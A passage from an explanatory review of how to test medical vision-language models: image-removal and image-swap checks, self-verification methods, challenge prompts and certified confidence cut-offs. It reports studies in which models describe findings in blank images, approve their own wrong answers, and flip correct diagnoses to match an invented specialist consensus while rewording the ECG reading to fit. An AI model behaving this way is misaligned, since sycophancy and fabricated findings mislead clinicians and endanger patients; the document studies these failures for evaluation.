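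Part of this correlation is arithmetic. A Dangerous answer has to be consistent, so the Dangerous share cannot exceed 100% minus the flip rate. For MedGemma on PadChest, that limit was 18.3%. The correlation between flip rate and the share of consistent answers that stayed the same without the image is weaker, at −0.57, and with only ten points it cannot be reliably distinguished from zero. The points are also not independent, since they come from two base models and two datasets.

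Fine-tuning a model for consistency can make it rely more on text, but doesn't always. In MedGemma, tuning all layers for consistency raised the share of consistent answers that didn't need the image from 45% to 82% on MIMIC-CXR and from 49% to 80% on PadChest. In LLaVA-Rad, tuning lowered that share from 94% to 72% on MIMIC-CXR and from 100% to 60% on PadChest.

### What an unchanged answer means

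A model may be using the image even if its yes-or-no answer stays the same without it. In one of Sadanandan and Behzadan's examples, a model put the probability of an acute abnormality at 7% with the image and 18% without it. It answered "no" both times, but the image had made "no" more likely. Even for LLaVA-Rad on PadChest, removing the image nearly always shifted the probabilities.

Answers with and without the image can also match by chance, as Hao and Floresca point out. If a model read every film perfectly but answered "yes" whenever it had no image, 81% of its answers on the PadChest set would count as Dangerous, because "yes" is the right answer to 81% of the questions. On a balanced set, about half would. The 54% and 61% for the tuned MedGemma models on PadChest are therefore weak evidence against them. LLaVA-Rad's 98.5% is harder to attribute to chance, especially as its accuracy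 there was 82.6%, barely above the 81% it would get by answering "yes" every time.

The labels describe what an answer depends on, so an Ideal answer can also be wrong. When removing the image changes a yes-or-no answer, exactly one of the two answers is correct. For the tuned LLaVA-Rad on PadChest, all 219 Ideal answers were wrong, so the model would have done better on those questions without the image. For the MedGemma model with five tuned layers, 99.6% of the Dangerous answers were right. PadChest has a high share of "yes" answers, which favors a model that depends on the text.

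### Pairs of questions about one image

Another approach keeps the image and changes the question so that the right answer changes too. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProbMed, a benchmark of 57,132 yes-or-no questions about 6,303 medical images. It pairs each question about a true finding, organ or location with a question about a false one. For example, if an image shows thickening of the pleura in the upper and middle lungs, the model must answer "yes" to a question about that location and "no" to one about the lower lungs. It scores only if both answers are right.

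GPT-4o answered 76.3% of single questions correctly but got both questions right in 55.6% of pairs. Much of that drop comes from the stricter scoring, since accuracy of 76.3% on single questions would give 58.2% on pairs if errors within a pair were independent. LLaVA-Med-v1 had a larger gap. It scored 52.3% on single questions and 17.9% on pairs, below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that it often gave the same answer to both questions. A model that always answered "yes" would score 50% on single questions and zero on pairs.

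A clinician can ask the model about two statements that cannot both be true, such as "the heart is enlarged" and "the heart is of normal size". If the model agrees with both, at least one answer is wrong. If it agrees with only one, it may still have relied on the case history instead of the image.

### Leading models without the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from quiz questions published by the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% on the *New England Journal* questions and from 87% to 83% on the *JAMA* questions. The researchers then selected 175 *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 still got 38% of these right from the text alone, while random guessing would get 20%.

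The answer options explain much of that surplus. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's text-only accuracy dropped to 20%. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out. GPT-5 was therefore using both the image and the familiar options.

Felizzi and colleagues replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with a blank placeholder. Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points for Gemini 2.0, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5 for GPT-5-mini and 27.9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy fell largely because it refused to answer, so its larger drop does not show that it reads images better. Refusing was the safer response, because the other models often described findings that a blank image could not contain, such as changes on an electrocardiogram (ECG).

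In *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when they had no image. These ratios include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% with the image and guesses at random without it would keep 67% of its accuracy. But guessing doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 44% of 2,000 five-option medical questions without images, where random guessing would average 20%, and 66% with them. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, and it outscored both the leading VLMs and the average radiologist on the benchmark's held-out test.

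They do not claim that models never use images. Their more immediate warning for clinics is about failed uploads. When they asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose images they had not supplied, it diagnosed diseases, including melanoma and heart attacks, more often than it reported normal results or refused. If a skin photograph fails to upload and the clinician doesn't notice, the model could return a detailed and alarming diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

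Newer models have the same weakness. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on medical and general questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered between 76% and 100% of the questions that came with a blank or wrong image. A separate program that measured how well the image matched the question would have let through only about 10% of these cases, but it would also have rejected some valid ones.

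Poor image quality can produce a milder version of the problem. Hao and Floresca started with images that MedGemma had read confidently and correctly. They blurred the images or added noise in steps until the last image was completely black, and let the model decline to answer. They found the first step at which the share of confident, correct answers was no higher than the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent answer. At that step, the model still answered 16% to 100% of the cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of damage.

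### Another patient's image

A model's accuracy without an image depends heavily on its default answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three VLMs then said "no" to every question they answered about whether a finding was present, so their accuracy matched the share of those questions whose correct answer was "no".

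Their main test used real X-rays from other patients. One replacement had the same status as the original for the finding in question, and the other had the opposite status. A perfect reader would change none of its answers after the first swap and all of them after the second. Among answers that were originally correct, these shares changed:

| Model | Changed with a same-status image | Changed with an opposite-status image |
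|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

The first three models used the image, but they repeated about half of their originally correct answers after the replacement had made those answers wrong. Mistral's answers changed about as often whether or not the finding changed, and LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Overall accuracy would not have shown this. A text-only model scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, ahead of both Mistral and LLaVA-Med.

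Results also varied by finding, so a model that passes the test for one finding may fail it for another. After an opposite-status swap, the systems that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation, but most changed fewer than 6% on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

Lotfinia and colleagues chose the replacement films only by whether the finding was present. A replacement may also lack a breathing tube or come from a different kind of machine, and the model may be responding to that. Covering the finding with a black box is more specific but harder to interpret. The three VLMs changed 18% to 34% of their correct answers when the finding was covered, but two radiologists given the same task changed only 38% and 13% of theirs. Evidence often remained outside the box, so an unchanged answer may still come from the image.

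Swapping in a look-alike image is an even harder test. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, found that this lowered small open-weight models' accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. Some of the difference may arise because two chest X-rays resemble each other far more than two holiday photographs do. In a smaller test of 400 questions, one model given further training on medical images scored 58.8% with the image and 54.8% without it. Its base model scored 56.5% with the image and 34.5% without it, so the extra training had mostly improved its answers from text.

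### Running the check on one case

To check whether a single answer depends on the image, the clinician opens a new chat and sends the same text without the image. The prompt should not mention that the image is missing, because Asadi and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.1 to guess without an image lowered its accuracy. In another new chat, the clinician sends the same text with a de-identified image of the same type from a patient known to have the opposite finding. Each version needs several runs, because if the original image produces "yes" in eight runs out of ten, a single "no" after the swap is weak evidence that the model used the image.

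| Result | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No image: the model declines | It can detect a missing image | Whether it reads a real image correctly |
| No image: same answer | The text is enough to produce the answer | Whether the image also supported it, and whether it is right |
| No image: different answer | Having an image affects the answer | Whether the finding itself mattered, and which answer is right |
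| Opposite finding: same answer | The answer probably does not depend on the finding | Whether the model ignored the images or misread one of them |
| Opposite finding: answer changes to match | The answer depends on something that differs between the images | Whether that is the finding or, say, a tube, and whether the original answer is right |

If the answer stays the same after both changes, the clinician should not count it as evidence from the scan, though it may still be a sensible reading of the history. For a draft report, the comparison needs to be made finding by finding, because the wording will vary between runs anyway.

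A model that declines to answer when the image is missing may still miss a mix-up between two patients' films. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline when the image did not fit the question. After training, it still answered as if the image were valid in 0.4% of cases with a blank image, 3.5% with an image of a different type, and 24% with the wrong image of the right type. The training also increased how often it declined questions that came with the correct image, from 3% to 15%.

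## Can a model check its own answer?

Self-verification means asking the model whether its answer is correct. This is quicker than sampling an answer 20 times or swapping the X-ray, which also require someone to interpret the result. But in tests on medical images, small open-weight models approved most of their own mistakes. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same chat can make a model change right answers as well as wrong ones.

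The argument for self-verification is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Solving x³ + 2x = 33 takes some thought, but it is easy to confirm that x = 3 works. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification Mirage* that an answer about an image may be no easier to check than to find. To check "fracture of the left sixth rib", the model has to find the fracture and count the ribs again, and all it has gained from the first attempt is a plausible answer to test.

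### Checking an explanation claim by claim

Some early medical work on self-verification used only text and broke the check into small factual questions. In *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024) described a method called Two-phase Verification, in which the model answers a question, explains the answer step by step, and writes a verification question for each step. In one example, the explanation includes the claim that ringed sideroblasts (immature red blood cells with a ring of iron) are a feature of iron overload, and the verification question is what condition these cells typically indicate.

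The model answers each verification question twice, first without the claim and then with the claim as context. A separate language model tests whether the two answers entail each other. The uncertainty score is

number of inconsistent statements / total number of statements

so an explanation with one inconsistent statement out of five scores 0.2. An earlier method, chain-of-verification, compared the independent answer directly with the claim. Wu and colleagues added the second answer because a direct comparison can go wrong when the two texts differ in wording or detail.

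The method was tested on two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, using three sets of biomedical questions. Its average AUROC was 0.586, compared with 0.567 for chain-of-verification and 0.533 for semantic entropy. Asking the model whether each step was true scored 0.526, barely better than chance. Llama 2 is long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. With any model, the method misses a false claim that appears in both answers, a weakness it shares with repeated sampling. A question about ringed sideroblasts also tests the model's medical knowledge, not its reading of the slide.

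### How often models approve their own mistakes

Jin and colleagues tested self-verification on images, using six open-weight VLMs and five sets of medical questions. Each model first answered a question. In a new chat, the same model received the image, the question and the proposed answer, with no indication of where the answer came from, and judged it correct or incorrect. (Software can also read the probability that a model assigns to such a verdict, a score known as P(True).) A language model then graded the original answers against the reference answers and agreed with a human expert on 98 of 100.

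On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, with rates ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. They also accepted about 81% of their right answers, which gives a balanced accuracy of only 55%. At these rates, a model that answered 41 of 100 questions correctly, which was about average in a later part of the study, would accept 33 right answers and 42 wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 56% would be wrong, compared with 59% of all 100 answers.

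The type of question made some difference, but self-checks were not reliably safe for any type. In a smaller comparison of five VLMs, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. All six models in the main study have at most about 8 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may do better.

Every model was also more lenient towards its own wrong answers than towards those of the other five. Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer, which produced 122,364 verdicts. They adjusted for how lenient each checker was in general and how convincing each model's errors were to all checkers. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were then 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the checker had produced it. Odds are the number of acceptances divided by the number of rejections. A checker that accepts half of the comparable errors from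 other models would accept 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 90% at a ratio of 8.53.

This may partly reflect a preference for the model's own answers, right or wrong. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the preference was on average 7 points stronger for wrong ones, but the difference was 26 points for Gemma-4-E4B and close to zero for MedGemma-1.5-4B, which had the highest odds ratio in the main analysis. A checker that solved the question again and approved any matching answer would also favour its own errors. The finding is a reason to try a different model as the checker.

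### Hiding the first answer

A model may accept a wrong answer because seeing that answer proposed influences its judgment. Jin and colleagues took 255 cases in which Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted an answer and asked it to judge a competing answer to the same question. It also accepted the competing answer in 187 cases. When the two answers were "yes" and "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

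One remedy is to hide the first answer and have the model solve the question again, but this rarely corrects an error. Among answers already known to be wrong, the new attempt repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. In a separate scoring of 1,503 wrong answers, the second attempt was right only 8.3% of the time. The proposed answer may well influence the verdict, but hiding it does not help much if the model misreads the image again.

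Jin and colleagues tried directing models to the relevant part of the image, by marking it or cropping the image to it, on 194 model-question pairs. Both changes made the models accept fewer answers, but neither significantly improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

More specific help did improve accuracy in another experiment, where five models checked claims about whether a boxed region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts without extra information, 57% when given the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when given a true but irrelevant coordinate. Even when the prompt practically contained the answer, they gave a wrong or unusable verdict 43% of the time, so a very reliable check is unlikely to come from these models alone.

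### From a broad verdict to a narrow question

Jin and colleagues propose a remedy called MirageCheck, which replaces the broad question "Is this correct?" with a narrow one about the image. It uses the same model for every step, in separate chats that each contain only part of the information. It rechecks only answers that the model has already accepted.

Suppose a chest X-ray shows one side completely white, and a model is asked why. It answers "large pleural effusion" and, when asked to verify this, accepts it. The first stage, Contrast, begins by asking the model the same question in a new chat, without the first answer. This time it answers "collapsed lung". In another chat, the model gets both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them: is the windpipe shifted towards the white side, away from it, or not at all? A large effusion tends to push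 the windpipe away from the white side, while a collapsed lung tends to pull it towards that side.

In the second stage, Measure, the model receives the image and the question about the windpipe, but neither diagnosis. It reports that the windpipe is shifted towards the white side. The software saves this observation so later steps cannot change it.

The last stage, Bind, gives the model the saved observation and the two diagnoses in random order, without the image or any sign of which diagnosis came first. The model picks "collapsed lung" as the better match, so the software withdraws its approval of "large pleural effusion". If the windpipe had been shifted away from the white side, the software should have kept its approval.

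The second diagnosis determines what to look for but does not count as a vote. The result still depends on the model reading the windpipe correctly. Bind can also only choose between the two diagnoses it receives, and both may be wrong, for instance if a surgeon has removed the lung. A clinician could do the same without the software by asking which visible feature would separate two diagnoses and looking for it on the film.

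Jin and colleagues compared MirageCheck with several alternatives. The strongest was self-grounded verification, in which the model writes down its visual findings before it sees the proposed answer. In the main comparison, MirageCheck lowered the mean false acceptance rate from 58.9% to 39.5% and raised balanced accuracy from 57.8% to 61.2%. The paper is inconsistent about the size of these gains. Its abstract reports a 14.6-point drop in false acceptance, and its model-by-model results imply the same drop, from 59.4% to 44.8%, and a 2.6-point rise in balanced accuracy.

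MirageCheck is still weak by either set of figures. The main comparison implies that it rejected 38% of right answers, up from 26% with self-grounded verification. On the expert-level questions in MedXpert-QA, its balanced accuracy was 51.8%, slightly below the 52.5% for self-grounded verification and close to the 50% expected by chance.

Asking the narrow question seems to help more than a second attempt alone. On the PMC-VQA dataset, withdrawing approval whenever a new answer disagreed with the original reduced false acceptance from 72% to 65%, while the full procedure reduced it to 40%. MirageCheck needed about nine model calls per answer, measured on two of the datasets. Jin and colleagues also tried a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts, which accepted more wrong answers than MirageCheck did. But they ran those verdicts at temperature zero, so the nine would have been nearly identical.

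Some systems also feed the verdict back to the model so that it can correct its answer. Jin and colleagues ran such a loop for five rounds on 6,000 answers. With ordinary self-verification, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it ended at 41.3%, so the method prevented the decline but did not noticeably improve the answers. MirageCheck also reduced the share of initially wrong answers that were approved at least once from 88% to 43%, although for MedGemma the share rose on three of the five datasets. The prompt for each new attempt asked for "a corrected answer", and that wording may have led the models to abandon right answers.

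### Asking "Are you sure?"

A clinician who doubts an answer is more likely to question it in the same chat than to start new ones. The model's next output then depends on its earlier answer and on the user's doubt. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a challenge could expose answers that did not come from the image. If the model changed those answers more readily than image-based ones, a clinician could use the challenge as a quick test of grounding.

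The researchers gave a leading commercial VLM the same 60 Italian exam questions used in their earlier blank-image study, with either the real image or a blank one. The instructions allowed the model to decline if it could not interpret the image. The researchers then challenged its answers in two ways, repeating each challenge up to ten times. One challenge was "Are you sure about this answer? Reconsider carefully." In the other, they told the model that three independent specialists had reviewed the case and agreed on a particular different option.

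| Challenge | Changed at first challenge, real image | Changed at first challenge, blank image | Average changes over ten challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 62.5% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Invented consensus | 94.4% | 98.1% | 1.9 |

These percentages cover only the questions that the model had initially answered with both the real and the blank image, 56 for "Are you sure?" and 54 for the invented consensus. "Are you sure?" changed slightly more answers with the real image, the opposite of what a grounding test would need. The difference is borderline, because eight answers changed only with the real image and two changed only with the blank one. The invented consensus changed nearly every answer, which left little room for a difference between images. A second commercial model changed far fewer answers under the consensus but also showed no clear difference between images. On 38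 of the questions, it changed 34% of its answers with the real image and 37% with the blank one.

Some answers would have changed even without a challenge. Before the first challenge, two identical runs gave different results on three of the 60 questions with the real image and five with the blank one. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) proposes a measure that corrects for this kind of instability, so that researchers do not mistake it for deference to the user. Instability explains only a small part of the result in the Italian study.

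The two challenges had different effects. When the model changed an answer at the first mention of the invented consensus, it always switched to the option the specialists supposedly preferred, and it kept most of those new answers. When asked "Are you sure?", which suggests no alternative, it often kept switching. On one question, a blank image replaced the ECG. The model first wrote that the image was empty but answered anyway. After the first challenge, it described an irregular heart rhythm in the blank image. Two challenges later, it wrote that the image appeared empty and that it might have described something that was not there, then chose yet another option. It changed its answer at all ten challenges.

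With the real ECG, the model first described the trace correctly and diagnosed a heart attack affecting the front wall of the heart. After the invented specialists favoured the back wall, it changed its diagnosis to match theirs and described a raised segment of the trace as lowered. Because the new description supported the new diagnosis, a clinician who read only the final answer could mistake it for the result of a careful second look.

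Allowing the model to decline did not help much either. It initially mentioned the missing image on 35 of the 60 questions but answered 29 of those anyway. It declined only four to six questions in each run, and under pressure it went on to answer all of them.

### Does a challenge do more harm than good?

Felizzi and colleagues found that 99 of 100 changed answers went from right to wrong, mostly because of how they selected the questions. They counted changes on 38 questions that the model had answered correctly in all ten earlier runs, both with and without the image. When the new tests began, it was right on all 38 with the image and on 37 without it. A right answer can only change to a wrong one, so almost none of the changes could have been improvements. Zhao and colleagues designed the set of challenges that Felizzi and colleagues adapted. On text-only judging tasks, they found that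 56% to 63% of changes made the answer worse.

The sample is also limited to one exam in one language. The researchers counted a question as needing the image if the model answered it correctly only when it had the image, and only four questions qualified. On all four, the model dropped its correct answer at the first challenge of either kind. That is worrying, but four questions are too few to estimate how often this would happen in practice.

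*Too agreeable to be accurate?* (2026), a broader comparison by Samsel and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. They asked ten language models "Are you sure?" about their diagnoses of written cases, without adding any clinical information. Overall accuracy fell, and more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, according to *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026).

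The usual explanation for such changes of answer is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models can acquire when developers train them on human ratings. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that uncertainty about the answer also plays a part. If so, a change of answer may give some indication of reliability, but it also reflects the model's response to social pressure.

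Models also differ in how readily they change their answers. In *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills*, OpenAI's o1-preview changed 12 of 40 answers to text questions after being asked "Are you sure?", and its accuracy fell from 90% to 78%. The other models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, never changed an answer. These are all old models, but the contrast shows why resistance to change is not a useful check by itself, since a model that confirms every answer also confirms its mistakes.

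Some evidence suggests that asking a model to reconsider its answer can improve accuracy. *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models* found that the prompt "Please reconsider" raised accuracy on urinalysis images by an average of 7.6 percentage points, with gains of 2 to 12 points. This evidence would be weaker if the researchers repeated only the questions that the models had answered wrongly, because accuracy could then rise but not fall.

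A clinician cannot challenge only the wrong answers. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions, and challenging every answer changes a quarter of the right ones and a quarter of the wrong ones. The challenges will make 20 right answers wrong and correct at most five wrong ones, leaving accuracy at 65% or lower.

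## Can a confidence score decide which answers need review?

A yes-or-no self-check gives a clinic only one way to split answers into those to accept and those to review, whereas a confidence score lets the clinic choose the cut-off. It is hard to find a cut-off that will keep the error rate among accepted answers below a stated limit for future patients. In a 2026 test of nine scores, researchers found such a cut-off for some models when the limit was 20%, for few at 10% and for none at 5%.

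### How software computes the scores

The simplest scores use the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. One is their geometric mean,

exp((1/T) Σ log pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability of token t and T is the number of tokens. Suppose a model answers "right lung", with a probability of 60% for "right" and 96% for "lung". The score is √(0.60 × 0.96), or about 0.76. The side was the only doubtful part, and the easy word after it raised the score.

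Token entropy also reflects the probabilities of tokens the model did not choose. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, compute a confidence score from it as 1 − H̄/log 100, where H̄ is the average entropy over the 100 most likely tokens at each step. If the probabilities at one step are 60%, 30% and 10%, the score for that step is about 0.8, although the most likely token has only a 60% chance. The score is useful for ranking answers, but it is not the probability that an answer is right.

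Stated confidence is a number the model writes when the prompt asks for one. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether its proposed answer is correct, so two answers that would both get a "yes" can score 0.55 and 0.95.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes while it processes the question and answer. In its simplest form the score is

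σ(w·h + b)

where h is a hidden state, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets w and b using answers already marked right or wrong. More elaborate probes use several layers of the network. One called BICR learns from the contrast between hidden states for the real image and for a blank one.

| Score | What the software reads | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
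| Token probability or entropy | Probabilities of the tokens in the answer | An interface that returns token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A number in the model's text | Ordinary chat access |
| P(True) | Probability of "yes" in a follow-up question | Token probabilities and one more pass through the model |
| Probe | Hidden states | In practice the model's weights, plus marked answers for training |

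Agreement among repeated answers can also serve as a score. It needs only chat access but takes many runs. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can use any of these methods, while one that relies on a commercial service may be limited to stated confidence and agreement.

Some evidence suggests that hidden states carry information that stated confidence loses. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) reports that training a model to answer and state its confidence at the same time can push the stated numbers towards the two extremes. The paper's method, DualRead, leaves the trained model unchanged and combines two readings of its hidden states. The first, taken before the answer, estimates whether the model can solve the question. The second, taken afterwards, assesses the answer and its visual support. With two VLMs, DualRead ranked answers better than stated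 confidence did and was better calibrated.

### Correcting overconfidence

Models' raw confidence is usually too high. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight VLMs with 2 to 38 billion parameters, measuring confidence by agreement among 20 samples. All eight were overconfident. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, averaged 95% confidence but 65% accuracy. Larger models were generally more accurate but not better calibrated, and no prompting strategy helped consistently. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) also reports miscalibration across VLMs, though less in models that reason with images.

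Platt scaling is a simple correction that works well if the clinic has some marked answers. It fits a curve that converts each raw score into a more realistic one. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut the average calibration error of stated confidence from 24 percentage points to 4 on closed-ended questions, and from 42 to 4 on open-ended ones.

But Platt scaling cannot change the order of the answers. If it converts 95% to 65% and 85% to 50%, a wrong answer that started at 95% still ranks above a right one that started at 85%, so AUROC stays the same. To change the order, Byun and colleagues added a second signal:

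σ(a·c + b·h + d)

Here c is the raw confidence, h is the image-adjusted entropy that Liao and colleagues developed, and a, b and d are fitted to marked answers. Using this formula raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and by 7.3 on open-ended questions. On closed-ended questions the results were inconsistent, and the gap between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" worked better than the entropy as a second signal. Computing the entropy also requires generating 20 more answers per question. About 100 to 200 marked examples were enough to fit the formula, far fewer than are needed to certify a cut-off.

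Other researchers have tried to improve the stated confidence scores themselves. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026, first presented in 2025), Du, Wang and colleagues warned the model that it would be "punished" for a confident mistake, then challenged its answer. A separate language model read the exchange, without the image, and assigned a new confidence score. Across 1,179 closed-ended questions, the new scores were lower and reduced calibration error by about 40% on average. However, they were still little better than chance at picking out the wrong answers, with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.59 for the four VLMs.

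Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, fine-tuned two small VLMs to state better confidence. They showed the model four versions of each training question, combining the real or a black image with the original or altered answer options. They sampled ten answers to each version and trained the stated confidence to match the share that were right. One part of the training objective compares pairs of versions, j and k, that differ only in the image or only in the options:

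[(cⱼ − cₖ) − (aⱼ − aₖ)]²

where c is stated confidence and a is accuracy. If the model is right eight times in ten with the X-ray and three times in ten with a black image, its confidence should fall by 50 points when the X-ray disappears.

For MedGemma-4B, the results depended heavily on how much the test resembled the training data:

| Test set | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
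|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (used in training) | 0.628 | 0.926 | 0.146 | 0.184 |
| PMC-VQA (new) | 0.533 | 0.640 | 0.445 | 0.097 |
| MedXpertQA (new and harder) | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.656 | 0.184 |

The model became much better at ranking its answers on OmniMedVQA, though its calibration got slightly worse. On MedXpertQA, its calibration improved greatly, but its ranking stayed at chance level. Calibration error was 0.184 for both, so a clinic that looked only at that figure would have missed the difference in ranking.

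### Same AUROC, different coverage

Two confidence scores can have the same AUROC but differ in how many answers a clinic can accept without review. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the clinic allows at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong. The first score puts 40 right answers at the top and gives the other 60, of which 20 are wrong, the same lower value. The second puts five wrong answers at the top, then all 80 right answers, then the other 15 wrong ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. With the first score, the clinic can accept 40 answers without an error. With the second, no cut-off meets the limit, because the error rate is lowest when the clinic accepts the top 85 answers, and five of those (5.9%) are wrong.

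AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while a strict cut-off depends on the few answers with the highest scores. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that BICR and token entropy had almost the same AUROC on one dataset (0.627 and 0.625), but with cut-offs that met the same 20% limit, BICR accepted 2.1% of answers and entropy accepted 7.1%. On another dataset, the best-calibrated score had an average error of only 3.1 points, yet token entropy, which isn't a probability, allowed more answers to be accepted.

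### Certifying a cut-off

A clinic could grade a sample of answers, find the lowest confidence cut-off that keeps errors below 20% in that sample, and use it from then on. But the cut-off's low error rate may be due to luck. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose cut-offs this way with different models, scores and sample sizes, 409 of the 778 cut-offs had an error rate above 20% on new questions.

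Learn-then-Test adds a margin for that luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method in *Learn then Test* (2021). To accept or withhold answers with it, a clinic would take these steps:

1. Choose an error limit, such as 20%, and an acceptable chance that the procedure itself fails, such as 5%.
2. Fix the model, the prompt and the score, and collect local questions that played no part in developing them.
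3. List the candidate cut-offs before looking at which answers are right.
4. Have experts mark the answers. For each cut-off, count the accepted answers and the errors among them, and compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
5. Use the lowest cut-off whose bound is within the limit. If none qualifies, review every answer.

For n accepted answers with k errors, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the error rate r at which

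P(X ≤ k) = 0.05, with X ~ Binomial(n, r)

If the true error rate were higher than the bound r, a sample with so few errors would occur less than 5% of the time. With 24 errors in 200 accepted answers, the observed rate is 12% and the bound is 16.5%, so the cut-off meets a 20% limit. With 6 errors in 50, the observed rate is also 12%, but the bound is 22.3%, so the cut-off does not meet the limit.

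This calculation is valid for one cut-off chosen in advance. If the clinic tries 100 cut-offs, each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, one may well pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of cut-offs, so each must pass at the 0.05% level. The bound for 24 errors in 200 then rises to 21.2%, so the cut-off fails. It would pass with 21 errors or fewer.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a way to avoid the correction in their tutorial, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The clinic tests cut-offs in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first one that fails. The first cut-off has to accept enough answers to have a chance of passing, because even ten answers with no errors leave an upper bound of 26% on the error rate.

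By the same arithmetic, stricter limits require more accepted answers. With 100 cut-offs and the Bonferroni correction, certifying a 20% limit takes at least 35 accepted answers with no errors, and certifying a 5% limit takes at least 149. Even one error raises the number required.

If a cut-off passes, the clinic can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted answers will stay within the limit, provided future questions resemble the marked ones. The error rate is an average over accepted answers, so it does not give the chance that the answer about a particular patient is right.

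### What nine scores could certify

Khanmohammadi and colleagues applied this procedure to nine scores, five general-purpose open-weight VLMs and three datasets. SLAKE has 2,094 questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, GMAI-MMBench has 21,748 multiple-choice questions from many specialties, and PATH-VQA has 6,111 questions about pathology images. GPT-5-mini marked the answers against the reference. The researchers chose cut-offs on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. They trained the probes on everyday photographs to simulate a hospital with no medical training labels.

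Certified coverage is the share of test answers that a certified cut-off accepts, or zero if no cut-off qualifies. With one cut-off for all five models, the best confidence score had a certified coverage of 11.5% on SLAKE at a 20% error limit. The best result on GMAI-MMBench was 7.1%, and every score had zero coverage on PATH-VQA.

A hospital would normally use one model, and these pooled figures understate how well the scores work for a good one. The five models' accuracy ranged from 31% to 72% across the datasets, and a shared cut-off has to work for the weak models too. For each of the three most accurate models on SLAKE, the best score covered about half the answers. That estimate is slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best of four scores after seeing all the results.

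Relying on a confidence score without marking any local answers was risky. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues accepted every answer that scored at least 0.8 on either of two probes, the error rate among the accepted answers ranged from zero to 72% across the 28 cases where the rule accepted anything, and it exceeded 20% in 12 of them. A hospital with no marked answers could not tell whether its own error rate was low or high.

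The certified cut-offs stayed within the error limit much more often. In the tests of single models with different amounts of labelled data, 1 of 210 exceeded it, with an error rate of 20.3%.

### What 1,000 local labels buy

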